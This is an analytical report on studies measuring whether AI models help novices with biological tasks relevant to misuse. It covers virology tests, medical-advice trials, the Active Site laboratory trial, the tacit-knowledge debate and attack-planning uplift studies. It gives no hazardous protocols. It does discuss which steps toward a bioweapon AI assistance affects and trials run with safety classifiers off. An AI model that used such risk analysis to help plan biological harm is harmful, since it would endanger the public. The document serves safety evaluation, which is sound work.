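Ten people produced all the novice results on the multiple-choice and written tests, with only one or two participants per question in each task set. Participants knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected their effort. The available models also changed when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, though only 11% of participants used it. These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain but are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test.

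All eight task sets involved work on a computer. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, where a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site found no significant benefit.

### The public and medical advice

A larger study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found that people gained nothing from using models that did very well on their own. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about everyday illness and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind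 their choice. Each group provided 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

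If about a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, these odds imply that about 47% of the comparison group's answers did. The share of the models' advantage that users obtained is then roughly (33 − 47) / (95 − 47), or −0.3. For choosing a response, the share is close to zero.

The scoring may have exaggerated the gap between models and users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that listed several conditions would have had an easier test than participants, who listed only 1.33 on average. But the scoring cannot explain why the comparison group beat the chatbot users, because the same rule applied to both groups.

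### Where users lose the model's ability

Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the models received the full scenario. Users included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. So some of the loss came from what users asked, and a larger share occurred between the model's reply and the user's answer.

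The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what a patient brings and a well-formed question. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

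Even users who are given a complete question often pass an incomplete one to the model, which can make its answers worse. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) recruited online workers to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with one of two older models. On questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but its users got wrong, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first substantive message was not a close copy of the question, and users often left out details that a mathematics problem needed.

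In the 36% of cases where the model gave the right answer, the user submitted a different one. Participants in the medical study also had trouble picking out good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the models' unfiltered suggestions.

People also accept wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed doctors on questions about skin conditions without telling them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. In *ChatBench*, some users answered questions both before and after consulting the model. Following the model on those questions helped on average, with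 54% of users' wrong answers becoming right and 10% of their right answers becoming wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some participants probably scored lower because they trusted the models too little. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their own answers. Those who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it.

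Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, argues in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that a user who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Deferring to the model is the best policy if it is usually right, but a single undetected error may cause failure on a long task.

Some training appears to help people use a model well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. The trial used different cases and models from the study of the public, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, results from complete novices may not apply to attackers with some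 training, and the risk from highly skilled attackers is a separate question.

### What a medical result says about misuse

A member of the public with a worrying symptom and a novice planning an attack both need help in a field they do not understand. They have to decide what to tell the model and cannot easily judge its reply. The medical study is therefore evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge without its users benefiting from it.

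The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to real attackers. The participants received £2.25 for two short scenarios, whereas an attacker might spend months on a plan, consult several models and learn from mistakes. The Scale AI study came closer to these conditions. On most of its tests, novices with models scored higher over time, while the comparison group's scores hardly changed.

The comparison groups also differed, and a model has more room to help when the alternative is poor. Good websites already explain common illnesses to the public, so a chatbot had little to add. Specialist virology has no equivalent of the NHS website, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

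The biology tests, however, removed one of the main obstacles found in the medical study. Specialists wrote each question with all the relevant details and often a list of possible answers. A real novice would have to recognize that there was a problem and work out what information mattered. The novices' high share on the pathogen test may therefore overstate what they would obtain on their own projects.

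### Newer models

Newer models might ask better follow-up questions, make fewer mistakes or explain themselves more clearly. We would need to test people using these models to know whether this closes the gap, but some of the most prominent follow-up tests in medicine tested only the model. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study gave the product 60 written cases in 16 variations each, and found that the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

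*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated the test with six newer models and found that the results depended on the format. With the original prompts, the models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of the basic cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases in natural language, the score was 78.7% with free-text answers and 84.4% when the models had to answer with a single letter. ChatGPT Health had under-rated only one of four emergencies in the basic versions of the cases. These studies update the "model alone" score and show that it is less stable than it looks, but they provide little evidence of what people obtain.

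*ChatBench* gives some idea of how much of an improvement in models reaches users. GPT-4o outscored the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. With users, the gap shrank to 9 points (about a third of the original) if they went straight to the model and 5 points (a fifth) if they first tried the question themselves. It shrank partly because users sometimes corrected the weaker model's more frequent mistakes.

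A wider body of research shows a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a deficit of 0.23. The two analyses cover different sets of studies, and the newer estimate's margin of error includes the older figure, so the gap has not clearly widened, but there is no sign that it has closed.

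The earlier analysis also found that the result depended on which partner was stronger. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the human and AI together beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger and trailed the better partner by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A novice using a strong model is in the second situation, and can gain a great deal from the model while leaving much of its ability unused.

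In theory, a more capable model can even make a person and an AI less accurate together. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses people who treat an AI's advice as independent confirmation of their own view when the two share evidence. They count the shared evidence twice and become too sure of it. When the overlap is large, a stronger AI gives them more to double-count. This error is less likely to affect novices in specialist biology, who have little evidence of their own.

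For misuse, the newest models have been scored alone, but there are no matching data on users. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models alone score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It would be wrong to combine these figures with the novices' 27.7% in the formula, because the novices used older models. Novices with the latest models might score 30% or 55%, and the existing results don't show which.

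*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by Beam's developers in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or another recent model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the rest. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for this because it was small and because both models could help a great deal and still produce similar scores.

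### Agents that do the work

Much of the loss described so far happens when people pass information back and forth with a chatbot. An AI agent that carries out a whole task needs fewer exchanges. The user states a goal and receives finished work, so on a purely digital task, a person using the model should score close to what the model scores alone.

The coding tasks in the Scale AI study, which came from a benchmark of biology-related programming described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), hint at how much this could matter. On a task about designing DNA fragments, novices with models scored 77.8% and novices without them scored 16.7%. On another about screening DNA orders, both groups scored zero. When the benchmark's developers later had agents attempt the tasks alone, the leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents beat the median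 expert on both of these tasks and on a third about laboratory automation.

A novice who could hand the screening task to such an agent might go from zero to an expert-level score without understanding the answer. Neither source tested novices with the agents, so this is an inference. The user would still have to choose the right task, notice if the agent had misunderstood it, and do any physical work that followed. *AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. This fits the idea that handing over whole tasks helps, although the studies it combined were not designed to test that.

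If agents narrow the gap in this way, evaluators will have less reason to discount a model's own score when they estimate what novices could do on a computer. They would still have reason to discount it more for work that requires a person to describe what they see, choose between suggestions or use their hands.

### Scoring the person and the model together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making the three-score comparison a standard part of safety testing. They call the quantity of interest "harmful capability uplift" and define it as a ratio:

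U = person with model / person alone

A second ratio shows whether the combination beats both of its parts:

S = person with model / the higher of person alone and model alone

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices' accuracy was 10.4 without models and 41.3 with them, so U is about 4.0. The average model scored 41.1 alone, so S is about 1.0, and the novices added almost nothing to what the model could do by itself. If S were well below 1, users would be leaving some of the model's ability unused, and better habits or a better interface could raise the risk without any change to the model.

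U is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the level people reach. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a U of 4. If nobody can do the task alone, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made the task possible. With a small comparison group, though, a score of zero may be bad luck. Reporting all three scores alongside the ratios avoids most of these problems.

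The proposal also recommends larger trials, with enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It gives a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect, which looks too high because a fourfold uplift was enough to put novices ahead of experts on the pathogen test. Of nine earlier results it lists, four gave no sample size, and one of the others had only 24 participants in three groups.

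New models arrive faster than researchers can run trials of this size. Under the proposal, researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predict each new model's uplift from its benchmarks. They would run human trials only for spot checks and to follow up worrying predictions. The evidence so far suggests such predictions would be rough. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 medical exam questions matched to their scenarios, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

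When the same researchers replaced the human participants with an AI model playing the patient, the model named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results did not show which scenarios people would find hard. Chang and colleagues had more success by training a simulated user on real conversations. Its accuracy on new questions correlated with real users' accuracy at about 0.64, up from about 0.4 before training. That still leaves more than half the variation between questions unexplained, and the training required thousands of conversations with real people.

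## Does success on written tests carry over to laboratory work?

Zhang and colleagues found that models helped novices a great deal, but the novices did all their work on a computer. Someone making a virus also has to handle cells, liquids and equipment, notice when something has gone wrong, and fix it. Only one large trial has tested whether models help novices do this, and the effect was much smaller than most experts had expected from the models' scores on written tests.

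### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at work. Its 322 questions, some with images, focus on troubleshooting experiments. They cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but leave out overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology techniques.

In 2025, about three dozen leading virologists answered parts of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI safety research group. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

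Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken it. SecureBio had not recorded a higher score by then, so the 55% to 61% that Hindustan Times reports for the latest models may come from later models or a different version of the test.

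Developers could use tests like this to help rule out danger when models still scored below experts, but METR points out that they no longer can. However, a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model to do laboratory work, because specialists framed the questions.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so many of them knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

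All participants first received four hours of general training in using AI models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use both the models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen conversations for dangerous content.

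The comparison group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and they could read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked AI tools on the group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four members of the group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome was success at the middle three, which together model the core of the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants did these three as separate exercises, not as one continuous project.

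Each task came with a goal but no protocol. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items. Staff gave no technical help, but participants could try again as often as time allowed. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

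| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Cell culture was the only task on which the difference came close to statistical significance. The success rate was 68.8% for people with models and 55.3% for those without. If the models had no effect, the probability of a gap at least this large in their favour (the P value) would be 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

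Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five in one analysis that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the analysis's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a benefit of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

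They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each step. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it divided the tasks differently.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards the earlier ones, so a group that starts a task better tends to stay ahead. Still, the results suggest that models helped people begin tasks and get further with them.

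### What a null result can rule out

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Active Site planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Far fewer people did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

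If the baseline completion rate is 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rate of about 12%, and an odds ratio of 3 means about 17%. So if models had nearly doubled novices' chances of completing the sequence, a trial like this would still have missed the effect almost two times in three. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't show that models made no difference.

Most experts had expected a large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

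| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

A completion rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the model group, but there were four. Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear how wrong they were about the proportional effect of models. Their overall medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which falls within the 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio in the trial's main comparison.

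The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual rates, but they implied a ratio of only 1.3, close to the later pooled estimate. The virologists may have overestimated how easy the work is for beginners more than they overestimated the models. This reading is tentative because there were only 17 virologists.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the original 0.3% estimate, which makes sense if the forecasters think other obstacles would remain.

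Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about whether novices could do this kind of work at all. In the group without AI, about one in 15 people completed the core tasks in 156 hours, using only the internet and without a teacher. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the success of even a few novices should not be dismissed. The success rate without AI matters for estimating risk, as does the difference between the groups.

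### Everyone assigned, or everyone who attended

The cell culture result shows how much a finding can depend on which participants researchers count. Hong and colleagues' main, intention-to-treat analysis counted all 153 people, including the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Their second, per-protocol analysis counted only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
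|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Full attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The estimated benefit of models is almost the same in both rows, although the difference is statistically significant only among full attenders. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that models help only committed people. The second analysis left out 25 people, 13 with models and 12 without, including two from each group who had succeeded at cell culture. Leaving these people out raised both groups' success rates.

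Per-protocol analyses can mislead when different kinds of people drop out of each group. The risk seems fairly low here because the groups lost similar numbers of people with similar results.

Neither P value is strong evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks and did not adjust for the number of tests because they considered each task a measure of a separate skill. A simple correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and neither result would meet it. The evidence that models helped with cell culture comes as much from the earlier successes and smaller number of attempts as from the P values.

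### Between efficacy and effectiveness

Some of the trial's conditions were closer to those of an efficacy study, which tests the best case, and others to those of an effectiveness study, which tests ordinary use. The time limit may have been stricter than any a real attacker would face.

| Feature | In the trial | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices, mostly students | Effectiveness |
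| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Efficacy |
| Models | Free access to leading models from three developers | Efficacy |
| Skill with models | Four hours of training, no later coaching | In between |
| Use of models | As much or as little as each person liked | Effectiveness |
| Laboratory | Fully equipped, with materials supplied | Efficacy |
| Instructions | A goal but no protocol | Effectiveness |
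| Attendance | Paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study | Efficacy |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks, no study at home | Neither |
| Main analysis | Everyone assigned | Effectiveness |

The equipment, materials and pay helped both groups, so they probably raised absolute success rates without necessarily increasing uplift, the gap between the groups. Switching off the classifiers, giving people several leading models and training them to use AI could help only the model group. Participants otherwise used the models in quite an ordinary way, without prompts written for them by experts or tools connecting the models to laboratory software.

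The conditions were only partly favourable to the models, so the null result offers limited reassurance. It is reasonable evidence of what students could do with mid-2025 models in two months of half-days. It is much weaker evidence of what a highly skilled AI user could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of worst-case risk.

METR notes that participants may have been slow to learn how to get the most out of the models, and that other developers can take months to build useful tools around a new one. Both would make the trial underestimate what the same models could eventually do. But the trial did not require participants to find premises, equipment and materials without attracting attention, as an attacker would have to, so it overestimates how many people could complete the work on their own.

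### Why the models did not help more

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was wrong. Heavy users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than light users. People with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the trial, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

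The models also often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA, which required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, though their step-by-step instructions for cell culture were usable. Participants with access to models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

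If participants failed mainly because they followed this wrong advice, a model with better knowledge could raise their success rate without any change in their laboratory skills. It might not help them much if they failed mainly because they were clumsy or contaminated their samples.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tried to separate the two by reviewing the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. They could make both decisions on a computer, so models should have been especially useful.

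Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 eventually succeeded. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis suggested that most people had a workable plan and failed in the laboratory, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

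If 56 people had a workable plan and 12 succeeded, the success rate for the physical work was 21%. If only 29 had a workable plan, it was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate could be "as high as" 41%, because they can't know how the other participants would have done with the right plan.

The 41% has a selection problem. People who chose the right pieces were probably more careful or knew more biology, and the same qualities may have helped them in the laboratory. Classifying people by their last attempt is also a problem. Someone could have started with the right pieces, failed because of a laboratory error, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to different ones. That person would count as having chosen the wrong pieces, and their laboratory failure would be left out of the 41%.

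By a rough calculation, correct advice might have doubled the model group's success rate, which was 16%, or hardly changed it. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 did not have a workable plan. If they had used one and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the others, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group. If only 10% of the 31 had succeeded, the total would have been about 15 people, or 20%.

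There is also no matching figure for the internet group, which did slightly better on this task without any models. If its members chose wrong pieces just as often, the models didn't help people choose the right pieces, but they didn't make people's choices worse either. The reanalysis is good evidence that manual skill was not the only obstacle, but it doesn't show how large the other obstacle was.

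Researchers can test newer models on the same choice of DNA and method without running another laboratory trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when the prompts were poor. This second finding may matter more for novices, because they could use more of a model's ability if it gives good advice even when prompted poorly.

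They conclude that future trials with better models could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but participants would still have to follow the models' advice and complete the physical work. The forecasters, who knew the 2025 results but did not have the reanalysis, were cautious. They predicted that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

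### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise that cells look unhealthy. Many people who doubt that AI will lead to biological attacks argue that a chatbot cannot teach such skill. The trial produced new evidence for both sides.

Abi Olvera, a writer at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that building a weapon takes many steps and AI helps mostly with research and planning. The remaining steps require practical skill, suitable equipment and experience with the particular organism. Materials spoil, machines drift out of adjustment, and a person working in secret cannot call a technician or ask a colleague. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of contamination, which an experienced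 worker may notice by a faint smell before anything looks wrong under a microscope. A beginner in a makeshift laboratory might lose weeks without learning the cause.

Olvera calculates that if a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 0.5^7, or less than 1%. Help with one or two steps would leave the overall chance very low. As support, Olvera cites the Active Site trial, in which models seemed to help with individual tasks but not with completing the whole sequence.

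The calculation assumes that each step is attempted once and that the steps are independent, and neither was true in the trial. If a person could try each of the seven steps up to three times, with a 50% chance each time, the chance of completing all seven would be about 39%. The chance would be lower for many projects, because retries use up time and materials and only help someone who can tell that a step has failed. But a patient person with a steady supply of materials would have a better chance than the original figure of less than 1%.

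Participants who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others, perhaps because they were more careful or more determined. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives about 1%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. This is partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce the virus, though leaving cell culture out of the calculation still gives only about 2%. An average novice's chances at each step are therefore a poor guide to the chances of the most able few, who matter most for misuse.

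Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that this barrier is weaker than people assume. They say the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They put the time needed to learn to carry out a protocol reliably and recognise common failures at weeks to months, to adapt a protocol to new conditions at months to years, and to diagnose undocumented failures at years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

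As evidence, Jia and colleagues point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them learn from teachers, with working equipment and colleagues who notice mistakes, so it is weaker evidence that someone could learn alone and in secret.

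The cell culture results from the trial are more direct evidence for SecureBio's position. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge the cells' condition by looking at them, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one. Hong and colleagues describe this as much higher than expected, although they had assumed 53% when they planned the size of the trial. Results on the other two core tasks fell much further from their expectations. They had expected 58.5% of the internet group to assemble the DNA, but 18% did, and they had expected 42% to produce the virus, but 12% did.

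The low success rate on the DNA task is hard to attribute to poor manual skill alone, since about half of the people in the model group who requested materials had an unworkable plan. No one has reanalysed the virus task in a similar way, so its low success rate could reflect poor advice, lack of time or lack of skill. The length of the trial does not settle the cause either, because its 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, are at the low end of what Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs to carry out a protocol reliably.

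The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a barrier for novices, and Olvera accepts that AI helps with planning. They disagree mainly about how often a harmful project would need that judgement, and whether a beginner could avoid needing it by choosing a simpler route. A trial with harmless materials can show how quickly people learn particular skills, but not which skills an attacker would need.

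### A smaller pilot and the next trials

Before the Active Site trial, public studies of novices in a laboratory were rare, and they were either short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. The task took about three days, and everyone could try it twice.

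| | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The two groups' final results differ by one person. If o1 had made no difference and seven of the ten people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the o1 group half the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. The first attempts suggest that the model may have helped people get the procedure right sooner, but the groups were far too small to be sure.

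The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and speech often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. A written test would probably not reveal either difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim to describe in detail how people use models rather than to reach statistical significance. Such descriptions can explain why a model helps or fails, but estimating how much it helps still requires larger comparisons.

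Most participants in the Los Alamos study finished even without a model, which left little room for improvement. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem. So few people in either group finished the core sequence that one or two successes could change the result. A more informative trial would use tasks that some novices, but not most, complete without AI, or measure progress in stages. It could also last longer.

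Such trials are slow but not exceptionally expensive. METR estimates that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes regular trials to check what benchmark scores mean.

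One trial cannot establish how benchmark scores relate to laboratory success in general. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models of one generation, so the results do not show whether models with higher VCT scores helped more. Researchers would need results from several generations of models, with similar tasks and participants. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, which could provide a second result for comparison.

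Even a series of such trials would cover only novices. People with advanced biology training might gain more from a model, or might need it less. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or people skilled at using AI. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

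## What do trials of attack planning show?

Laboratory trials can only cover steps that volunteers can perform safely. To study other steps, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, researchers ask people to write plans for a hypothetical attack. Some use an AI model, and others use only the internet. Specialists then score the plans without knowing which involved the model, and the researchers treat any difference in average scores as the model's effect.

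A plan takes hours or days to write, so these trials can include more people and more kinds of weapon than laboratory trials. But their results are specialists' opinions of the written plans.

### Early trials

The first trials were small and found no clear effect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise several of them in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In 2024, RAND reported a trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with language models from summer 2023 and some without. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and also found no significant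 uplift.

Fifteen teams are enough to detect only a very large effect. If RAND had split them evenly, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average team with a model would outscore about 93% of the teams without one.

Anthropic tested how much its models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, with eight to ten participants in each group. Gupta and colleagues report an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean no improvement. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covered expert red-teaming and automated tests. Based on the trial and these tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, so in 2025 it released the model under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

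With groups this small, one participant can noticeably change the ratio. Suppose eight people without a model average 25% and eight with a model average 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. If one person in the first group had scored 65% instead of 25%, that group's average would have been 30% and the ratio 2.1.

Anthropic could act on such a small trial because it needed only to find that it could not rule out uplift. A company that adds safeguards only after finding statistically significant uplift needs a much larger trial, because a small one will usually miss a moderate effect.

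### Amazon's study of 527 participants

Amazon published a much larger study in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. (A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation without a nuclear explosion.) The model was a pre-release version that participants knew only by a made-up name.

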